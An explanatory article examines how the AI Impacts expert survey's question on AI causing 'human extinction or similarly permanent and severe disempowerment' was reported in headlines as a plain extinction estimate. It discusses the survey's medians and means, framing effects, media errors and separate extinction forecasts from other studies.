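# How headlines turned AI researchers' "extinction or disempowerment" estimate into "extinction"

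## What the survey asked and what the researchers answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks published AI researchers what they expect of the technology. Most of the questions are about when machines will be able to do things like fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every job better and more cheaply than a person. A few are about the consequences for humanity. In one of these, which has drawn wide press coverage, respondents give the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

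AI Impacts first published results for this question on its web page *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), where the question appears directly under the heading "Extinction from AI". Many news reports shortened it in the same way. But the question joins two outcomes with "or". The first is literal extinction, the death of every human being. The second is disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, which could leave billions of people alive. AI Impacts did not ask respondents in either year to divide their figure between the two.

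### Who took part

AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016, with outside collaborators, and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 team began with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It assigned a random half of them to a separate survey by other researchers and wrote to about 4,271 of the rest. Between June and August, 738 people (17%) responded, some only in part.

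The next round, in October 2023, was much larger. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, for a total of six venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of their recent authors. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, answered at least one question. After a small pilot in which paid invitations drew more replies, the team offered every participant $50 or an equivalent reward.

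The fullest account of the results is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which has two versions. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 findings, and the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers both 2022 and 2023. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held much the same opinions as those from the original two, which suggests that the wider pool did not distort comparisons with 2022.

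No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. Most questions went to a random subset of participants, and where the team suspected that wording might matter, it gave different versions to different subsets. Because the versions were assigned at random, a large gap between the groups' answers suggests a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answers. For example, in the 2023 ESPAI, some participants estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116. Grace and colleagues call the two ideas quite similar and do not know what explains the difference. Since answers to this survey are so sensitive to phrasing, a clause of eight or nine words could also affect them.

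### The wording

All three versions of the combined question open with the words "What probability do you put on", and all three contain the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in the period they cover:

- The any-cause version names "future AI advances" and sets no time limit.
- The loss-of-control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again without a time limit.
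- The 100-year version, new in 2023, repeats the any-cause version and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

Each participant who reached this part of the survey saw one version only.

The survey also put a separate question, the impact question, to everyone. Respondents were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. They were then to say how positive or negative they expected its overall impact to be "on humanity, in the long run", by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The scale ran from "extremely good", with fast-rising human flourishing as the example, through three milder results (mostly good, roughly neutral and mostly bad) to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

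Both questions cover more than extinction, but in different ways. The combined question joins two outcomes with "or", so a single answer covers both. Suppose one researcher puts 1% on extinction and 9% on a permanent loss of human control, and another puts the reverse. Both should write 10%, and readers can't tell their answers apart. Loss of control counts only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction.

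The impact question has no such threshold. It gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad result, and respondents decide for themselves what else counts. One might include a worldwide dictatorship that lasts for centuries, and another might include a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Respondents to the impact question also have to assume that very capable machines will arrive, which the combined question does not require.

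AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of the question, which allowed it to compare one cause with another, and a century with an unlimited future. But every version included the disempowerment clause, so comparing them can't produce separate estimates for extinction and disempowerment. A fourth version with "human extinction" alone, given to another random subset, would have shown how much the clause adds.

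### Why AI Impacts chose this wording

The 2016 survey asked the impact question but not the combined one, and the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad". The median was the same in 2022. Because it was unclear what respondents had in mind, AI Impacts also asked some of the 2022 participants the more specific combined question.

The medians on the two questions were close, and Grace and colleagues tentatively infer that most of what respondents counted as extremely bad was extinction or comparable disempowerment rather than some lesser disaster. But the answers matched less closely than the medians suggest. In 2023 the average was 9% on the impact question and between 14% and 19% on the combined one. Even a perfect match would apply only to extinction and disempowerment taken together, not to extinction alone.

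The wording was deliberately broad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains that the group wanted to capture scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", whether or not everyone dies. That is a sensible thing to measure, but Grace acknowledges that the answers do not show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction.

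### The answers

The table gives the results for both questions. The mean is the arithmetic average of the answers, and the last column shows the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%.

| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | 10% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, any cause | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Combined, any cause | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
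| Combined, loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Combined, loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Combined, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Impact, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Impact, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In 2022, only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either version of the combined question. The 10% median came from the 162 who answered the loss-of-control version, which had the higher median even though it was the narrower question. Readers in early 2023 had reason to treat that figure with caution because so few people had answered. The 2023 survey removed most of that concern, since 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of its three versions, and the medians for the two earlier versions were the same as in 2022.

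A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gave catastrophe a 5% probability, not that 5% of researchers expect one. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5%, but one of the five, or 20%, thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. If all five answer 5%, the median is the same and none of them expects a catastrophe.

The first of these groups also shows why the mean is so much higher than the median. Its five answers average 16.2%, the same as the real mean for the any-cause version in 2023, and most of that comes from the single answer of 60%. The median describes a typical respondent and doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean does, so a worried minority can raise it. Neither is the "true" number, but the mean is about three times the median, so a report that gives one without saying which can make the same data look much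 more or less alarming.

Respondents disagreed widely on both versions of the question. For the any-cause version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of those who saw the loss-of-control version gave 29% or more. In 2022, 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, the median answer to the combined question was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought about them little. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America.

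In the text of the paper, Grace and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as the share who gave "greater than 10%", but the chart with the same figures counts answers of 10% or higher, which is the description to use. The two descriptions could produce quite different shares because many people are likely to choose a round number like 10%.

The medians have hardly changed over time, but the mean for "extremely bad" rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then returned to 9% a year later. The means for the any-cause version did not fall similarly (15.7% and 16.2%), so the drop is weak evidence that researchers had become calmer about AI.

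AI Impacts combines the three versions of the question into one finding, that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Anyone who sees at least a 5% chance within 100 years, or from loss of control alone, should see at least a 5% chance over all time and from all causes. At least half of each group gave 5% or more, so at least half of all the groups together did too. The argument is sound as far as it goes, provided that the finding includes "or something similar".

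About 85% of the researchers who received an invitation in 2023 did not take part, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers were probably overrepresented. But it replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. This reply is persuasive for the median but less so for the mean, which a few very worried participants could raise.

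A larger doubt is how reliable such numbers are as forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that being experts in building AI does not make the respondents experts in prediction. The respondents' answers are better evidence of what the field believes than of what will happen.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, but the FAQ, which Grace wrote after the journal article came out, still lists the results as "coming soon", and research from 2026 still relies on the earlier rounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) puts an adapted version of the combined question to an audience at Harvard University and compares that audience with the 2023 respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, takes its most recent ESPAI forecast from the 2023 survey. The figures in general use therefore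 date from October 2023, before three years of rapid progress in AI.

The 2024 survey probably uses the same wording. AI Impacts reports that its questions have been almost entirely identical every year, apart from additions and small updates to task descriptions. If the combined question is also unchanged, the 2024 results will show whether researchers have become more or less worried, but they will still put extinction and disempowerment in one figure.

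## How the figure was reported, from the press release to the headlines

AI Impacts was the first to shorten the question. Its 2022 results page puts the loss-of-control version under the heading "Extinction from human failure to control AI" and the any-cause version under "Extinction from AI", with the full wording directly below each heading. The blog post that announced the results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), introduces the two versions as new questions "about human extinction explicitly" and gives their wording only in the footnotes. The body of the post reports a median of 10% for "x-risk" from humans failing to control AI, and 5% for "human extinction" from AI in general.

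X-risk is short for existential risk, which usually covers any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including kinds that people survive. The change of label therefore misled the first reader to comment on the post, who saw nothing odd in the two medians because the broader category should have the higher number. Only the exact wording showed that both labels referred to the same outcome. The narrower question did have the higher median, which Grace called weird.

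The paper on the 2023 survey is inconsistent in the same way. Grace and colleagues titled the relevant section "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioned the table of results as estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction". They kept the section title in the peer-reviewed version. But they wrote "outcomes as bad as human extinction" in the abstract of both versions, which fairly describes the combined question, and "human extinction or disempowerment" in one chart caption in the preprint. A journalist who read only the abstract would have seen more careful wording than one who read the section on the question itself.

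AI Impacts headed its January 2024 press release "Median AI expert says 5% chance of human extinction from AI" and gave the full wording, which includes disempowerment, only in the second paragraph. The group's current home page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, links to the 2023 paper, a summary and a reanalysis, but not to the release.

"Human extinction or similar" would have been a better short form, and it would have fitted in the heading of the release. AI Impacts used the phrase in a social media post on 4 January 2024, which DailyAI quoted, giving the median as 5% or more. The group's summary of the 2023 survey also uses it. Readers can't tell from "or similar" what the other outcome is, but they can tell that there is one.

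### Coverage of the 2022 survey

AI Impacts' 2022 results page lists ten notable citations of the survey, five of them from the *New York Times*. Two of those, both from March 2023, kept the disempowerment clause. Ezra Klein's column *This Changes Everything* quoted the loss-of-control version in full, with its median of 10%. In a joint article, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, put a slightly shortened form of the clause in brackets after "human extinction".

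Both pieces quote the question fairly but then argue as if extinction were the only outcome it covered. Klein asked whether readers would work on a technology that they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Harari, Harris and Raskin asked them to imagine boarding an airplane when half of its engineers give it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

Harris and Raskin dropped the disempowerment clause in "The A.I. Dilemma", a talk they gave the same month, which spread widely online. They wrote on one slide that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". That wording shows that the figure came from the loss-of-control version of the question. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* criticized the talk more generally for treating AI as a monster whose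 final goal may be extinction.

Other prominent people soon repeated the claim, and it drew rebuttals. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin told readers the claim wasn't true and named the physicist Max Tegmark, along with Harris and Harari, among those who had repeated it. Sundin also pointed readers to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

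The claim's "half" and "10% or greater" correctly describe a 10% median among the people who answered. But only 162 people answered that version, so half of them is about 81, out of some 4,271 researchers whom AI Impacts had set out to contact. The *New York Times* essay made the base look larger by referring to more than 700 researchers, the number who answered any part of the survey.

The larger 2023 survey removed most of the doubt about the sample. But a larger sample could not correct the claim's misstatement of what respondents had been asked, which came from leaving out "or disempowerment."

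At least one headline from the period avoided the problem. A *Fortune* article that linked to Grace's 2022 post referred in its headline to growing concern about "'extremely bad' A.I. risks". The phrase "extremely bad" comes from the impact question and takes up no more space than "human extinction".

### January 2024

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on one theme, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines were similar, but their numbers came from different survey questions.

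*New Scientist* ran the story as "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". According to its article, part of which OODA Loop reproduced, almost 58% of researchers saw a 5% chance of "human extinction or other extremely bad AI-related outcomes". This result comes from the impact question, where Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The impact question did not mention disempowerment, but the headline left out the other extremely bad outcomes that respondents might have had in mind.

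The mix-up is hard to spot because the median answer to both questions is 5%. A reader who checked the headline against the preprint would find a 5% figure in the section on extinction and could reasonably conclude that the magazine had used it.

Several outlets followed *New Scientist*. The Independent ran a short video under the headline *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) named the magazine as the place of publication. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) repeated Grace's remark from *New Scientist* that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity". Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* also used the 58% figure.

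Other reports used the combined question. IT Brew (2024) and IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) gave the median for its any-cause version. VentureBeat reported results from both questions. The source of the main figure in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is unclear. The opening sentence attaches 5% to AI becoming "uncontrollable", but the version of the question about loss of control had a median of 10%.

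The table compares ten reports. The last column shows which question the main figure on catastrophe came from.

| Outlet | Headline | Wording in the article | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Scientist* | "humans to go extinct" | "human extinction or other extremely bad AI-related outcomes" | Impact |
| The Independent | "humans to go extinct" | "extinction, or other extremely bad outcomes" | Impact |
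| FOX 9 | "human extinction" | "human extinction and other AI related outcomes" | Impact |
| Washington Examiner | "risk of extinction" | "extinction-level event" | Impact |
| Semafor | "wipe out humanity" | "existential threat"; "catastrophic consequences" | Impact |
| Gizmodo | "Human Extinction" | "wipe out humanity"; "human extinction" | Unclear |
| IFLScience, by Felton | "Destroy Humanity" | Full wording of the combined question | Combined |
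| IT Brew | "besides human extinction" | "future AI advances causing human extinction" | Combined |
| VentureBeat | No mention of extinction | "human extinction or severe disempowerment" | Both |
| Scientific American | "Apocalyptic Risks" | "extinction", with the disempowerment clause in brackets | Combined |

Seven of the ten headlines present the danger as extinction or the destruction of humanity. Three of those seven articles say further down that the figure covers more. Felton's quotes the combined question exactly, and those in *New Scientist* and the Independent mention other extremely bad outcomes. Semafor's article later uses vaguer terms that could include disempowerment but don't explain it. The Washington Examiner's "extinction-level event" could mean something as bad as extinction, though most readers will take it to mean extinction. Gizmodo's article never widens the claim.

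FOX 9 tried to include outcomes other than extinction but garbled the phrase in copying it. *New Scientist* had written "human extinction or other extremely bad AI-related outcomes". FOX 9 changed "or" to "and" and dropped "extremely bad", reporting a 5% chance of "human extinction and other AI related outcomes". Read literally, that could include almost any outcome involving AI.

The omission is clearest in IT Brew, whose sentence matches the any-cause version word for word through "future AI advances causing human extinction" and stops just before "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". VentureBeat's long article kept "severe disempowerment" near the top and in the later discussion of the results. The listing in Best of AI's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* (2024) suggests that its headline covered the forecast for human-level AI, not the catastrophe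 question.

FOX 9, the Independent and Semafor also left out the impact question's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which made the forecast seem unconditional. The Washington Examiner kept something close to this assumption, describing the risk if AI becomes smarter than humans.

Other mistakes concern the numbers:

- The Independent attributed to 48% of all participants a view that the paper reports for 48% of "net optimists", the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Among all participants the share was 58%.
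- Gizmodo wrote that roughly half of these optimists gave a "non-zero" chance of extinction. The paper's figure is for those who gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, so the share above zero could only be the same or higher.
- Felton called the 5% median a "mean", and IT Brew called it an "average", though the real mean was far higher.
- VentureBeat's opening presents "at least a 10% chance" of disempowerment or extinction as the view of respondents in general. About half of them held it, as the article explains further on.

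A report could be accurate about the outcome but wrong about the statistic, or the reverse. Felton describes the question best but mislabels the answer. FOX 9 gives the right percentage of respondents but describes an outcome that makes little sense. Piper (2024) cautioned readers of Vox's Future Perfect newsletter that even the most respected machine-learning researchers disagree with one another and are "radically uncertain" about where AI is heading, a caution that applies to all of these figures.

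### The objections in *Scientific American*

*Scientific American* restored the disempowerment clause in an article that criticized the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told the magazine that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything.

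The second complaint is correct about the impact question, so it counts against the 58% figure in *New Scientist*. It doesn't apply to the combined question, which contains no such assumption and which *Scientific American* itself was reporting. The complaint about perspective is harder to answer. Grace notes in the FAQ that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey first mentioned extinction, but everyone who answered the combined question saw the word "extinction" while choosing a number.

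Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven objected that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Grace is right on that narrower point, because a survey can establish what researchers believe even when they have no specific mechanism in mind, provided that nobody presents their belief as a risk analysis. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a risk analysis when they answered.

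Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the fact-check), criticized AI Impacts' choice of venues, which left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as Mitchell had done, which would leave a more junior group of respondents. AI Impacts' data supports this guess: researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the people it contacted in general. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who did reply gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all participants. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was lower, at 48%. More senior respondents might have lowered the figure a little, but they would not have eliminated the concern.

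The magazine also raised the question of AI Impacts' funding. Two of its supporters, Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, are connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace answered that such criticism is "probably hard to head off", but mentioned having written a long piece setting out arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and said opinion within AI Impacts was more varied than people think. In the later FAQ, Grace adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one donor. Outsiders can't test a statement about motives, but AI Impacts has published the questionnaire, so they can judge the framing for themselves.

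None of the critics in the article objected to the shortening of the combined question, and Van Erven shortened it too while attacking it. By then, supporters and opponents of the survey were arguing about extinction and no longer about disempowerment.

### Later uses

More recent descriptions still vary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a study of AI experts' opinions, reports that roughly 40% of respondents gave a greater than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes". This phrase is too broad, whereas the headlines' "extinction" was too narrow. It could include a war or pandemic from which humanity recovers, and the combined question excludes such disasters. The JLW Newsletter (January 2026) quoted the clause in full and gave both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) in a few sentences.

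AI Impacts has become more careful with its wording. Grace's FAQ of October 2025 uses "something like human extinction" and "extinction or similar". The group has since released results from the 2024 survey under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which doesn't mention a probability of extinction.

The same ambiguity affects estimates from outside ESPAI. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. It then listed individual estimates side by side, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", so it may not measure the same thing as Musk's number, but both appear under a headline about everyone dying.

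## How much of the estimate is literal extinction

Any future in which AI kills everyone also counts as "extinction or disempowerment", so a respondent with consistent beliefs can't give literal extinction a higher probability than the two outcomes together. At least half of the people who answered the any-cause version gave 5% or less. If their beliefs are consistent, the median for extinction can't be above 5%, and it could be far lower, even zero. The published median is therefore only an upper limit for extinction, though headlines treated it as an estimate.

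### A worked example

Suppose five researchers answer the combined question with 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The table shows three ways extinction could contribute to those answers.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined answer | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 11.4% |
| Extinction, if it is the whole of every answer | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 11.4% |
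| Extinction, if it is a modest part of each answer | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Extinction, if only D and E expect it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 9% |

If every researcher's whole answer refers to extinction, a headline reporting a 5% chance of extinction is correct. If extinction is only a fifth of each answer, the correct figure is 1%. If only D and E give extinction any chance, the median estimate for extinction is 0%, but the mean is still 9%, nearly all of it from E's answer.

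So nobody can convert the 5% into a figure for extinction by applying a single "extinction share". When only D and E expect extinction, it makes up about four-fifths of all the probability in the table, but its median is lower than when it makes up about a quarter. The means for extinction and disempowerment always add up to the combined mean, but the medians may not add up to the combined median. If only D and E expect extinction, the five researchers put 0%, 2%, 5%, 5% and 0% on disempowerment, so the medians are 0% for extinction, 2% for disempowerment and 5% for the two together. Finding the median for extinction alone would require knowing how the respondents themselves divided their figures between the two outcomes.

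### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

The ceiling applies only to one consistent person's beliefs. A separate group asked about extinction alone might not give lower numbers. In ESPAI, the loss-of-control version of the question had a higher median than the any-cause version in both years, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

AI Impacts offered two possible explanations after the 2022 survey. One was noise, since different random subsets of respondents answered the two versions and their answers need not be consistent. The other was the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how well it fits a picture in their minds. Naming "human inability to control" AI as the cause may make the catastrophe easier to picture and so seem more likely, even though it rules out other causes.

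The 2023 results make chance alone a less likely explanation. That survey had far more respondents, and the mean answers were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for any cause. Given how widely the answers varied (standard deviations of 26 and 23 points), a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys if the wording made no difference.

The effect is smaller than it looks from the medians, though. In the loss-of-control group, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% in the any-cause group. Because those shares fall on either side of one half and people tend to answer in round numbers, a four-point difference was enough to double the median.

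Narrowing the question did not always raise the answers. When the question added "within the next 100 years", the median was still 5% and the mean was slightly lower, at 14.4%. If the question had asked about "human extinction" alone, some respondents would have given a lower number because they would have left out futures in which people survive under AI control. Others might have reacted to the word "extinction" just as they did in the combined question and given the same number. Equal medians from one group asked the combined question and another asked only about extinction would therefore be weak evidence that respondents to the combined question had only extinction in mind.

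### Clues inside the survey

The close medians on the impact question and the combined question can't separate extinction from disempowerment, as explained earlier. Some respondents' written comments give a more direct clue. A random subset of participants received open-ended follow-ups after certain questions. AI Impacts says in its later FAQ that there is "some evidence that the fraction is low", meaning the fraction of the estimate that is literal extinction. It bases this on some respondents explicitly mentioning risks other than extinction, and on AI researchers commonly seeming to express more concern about other issues.

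The comments are modest evidence. AI Impacts had read only some of them when it noticed the pattern, and it gives no count. They may also overstate the pattern, because a respondent who meant extinction had little reason to explain a word already in the question. A respondent who described a world under AI control may still have thought extinction more likely. But the comments show that some respondents took the disempowerment clause seriously, so "extinction" is a doubtful label for the whole figure.

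Another part of the 2023 survey fits AI Impacts' impression of what worries researchers. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, each reached 73%. But a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and we can't tell which from the answers. A researcher could worry most about misinformation and still think that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

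Other surveys of AI researchers don't isolate literal extinction either. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome was 2%, but that phrase, as in ESPAI, can include outcomes other than extinction. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, and respondents judged only whether it was plausible.

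### Forecasts of extinction by itself

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the full results. The 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams and revised them. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasoning and, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

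Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Participants also forecast an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, with medians of 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters.

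The AI experts' median estimate for a disaster that leaves almost nobody alive was a quarter of their median for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Among the superforecasters, it was less than a fifth. The arguments that Hadshar collects from the teams help explain the difference. Skeptics of extinction pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also argued that people would defend themselves, and that AI might look for resources in space instead.

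On the other side, forecasters suggested that AI systems might use up resources that humans need, or make the Earth uninhabitable in pursuit of some other goal, such as by cooling it. Humans could also die as bystanders while AI systems fought one another. No AI would have to hunt down the last survivors in these scenarios, so the argument that people in remote places would survive is much weaker. That argument doesn't rule out disempowerment either, since people in remote places can lose control of humanity's future without anyone reaching them.

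The Forecasting Research Institute returned to AI risk in 2026, surveying its expert panel, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June. The resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, but the survey had no separate question about extinction. Respondents gave one forecast for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

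| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% die within five years | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% die within five years | 0.73% | 2.13% |
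| Experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% die within five years | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% die within five years | 5% | 10% |

None of these outcomes is the disempowerment in the combined question. ESPAI's wording would cover AI systems permanently ruling eight billion healthy people, but a count of deaths or survivors would not. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would count as a catastrophe in both studies, but would fall outside the combined question if humanity recovered. The 2026 survey also included a question on how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, but that is about some people losing power to others, while the combined question is about the whole species.

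### Why the figures can't be subtracted

Dividing the tournament's extinction forecasts by ESPAI's 5% is not a reliable way to find how much of the estimate is extinction, because the result depends almost entirely on whose forecast one chooses. The AI experts' median of 3% would make the share three-fifths. Grace and colleagues also list medians for nuclear and biological risk experts (2%) and general experts on existential risk (4.75%). Across all the groups, the share would range from 8%, using the superforecasters, to 95%, using the existential risk experts. The AI experts' median is also uncertain, since only 29 of them answered and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, which includes ESPAI's 5% for both outcomes combined.

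The tournament also gave its participants months and a reason to revise their views, while ESPAI's respondents took a median of about 16 minutes over the whole survey. ESPAI's any-cause version has no deadline, while the tournament's forecasts covered extinction only up to 2100. In a follow-up survey, participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. When the deadline for extinction moved from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%, and the AI experts' from 6% to 7%.

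Hadshar also uses this follow-up to argue that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI, from 0.225% to 1%, once they assume such systems will arrive. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about human extinction and doesn't specify AI as the cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as in the follow-up. Some or all of the increase may therefore come from the change in wording.

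A later study by the institute shows how much the deadline and the outcome together can change an estimate. In the podcast episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk. The concerned group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. The researchers then asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction and cases in which AI at least halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%.

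A 250-fold disagreement had almost disappeared, but the researchers changed the period and the outcomes at the same time, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that two people can disagree widely under one definition of AI catastrophe and nearly agree under another, so a figure for one definition shouldn't be reported as a figure for the other.

### Percentages and odds

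All of these comparisons assume that people's answers reflect fairly stable beliefs. Karger and colleagues found a reason to doubt this when they surveyed college graduates alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

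The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Asking for a percentage may draw people toward whole numbers between 1 and 99, while examples like lightning may draw them toward very low probabilities, so neither answer is obviously what they really believe.

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but expect technical training to reduce it. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, although one would expect experience with unlikely events to lower them. They concede elsewhere that people may think more about a subject because it already worries them, which weakens this point.

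AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. The many answers of 10% or more would also be hard to explain as failed attempts to express a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that, to its knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if others replicate it, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

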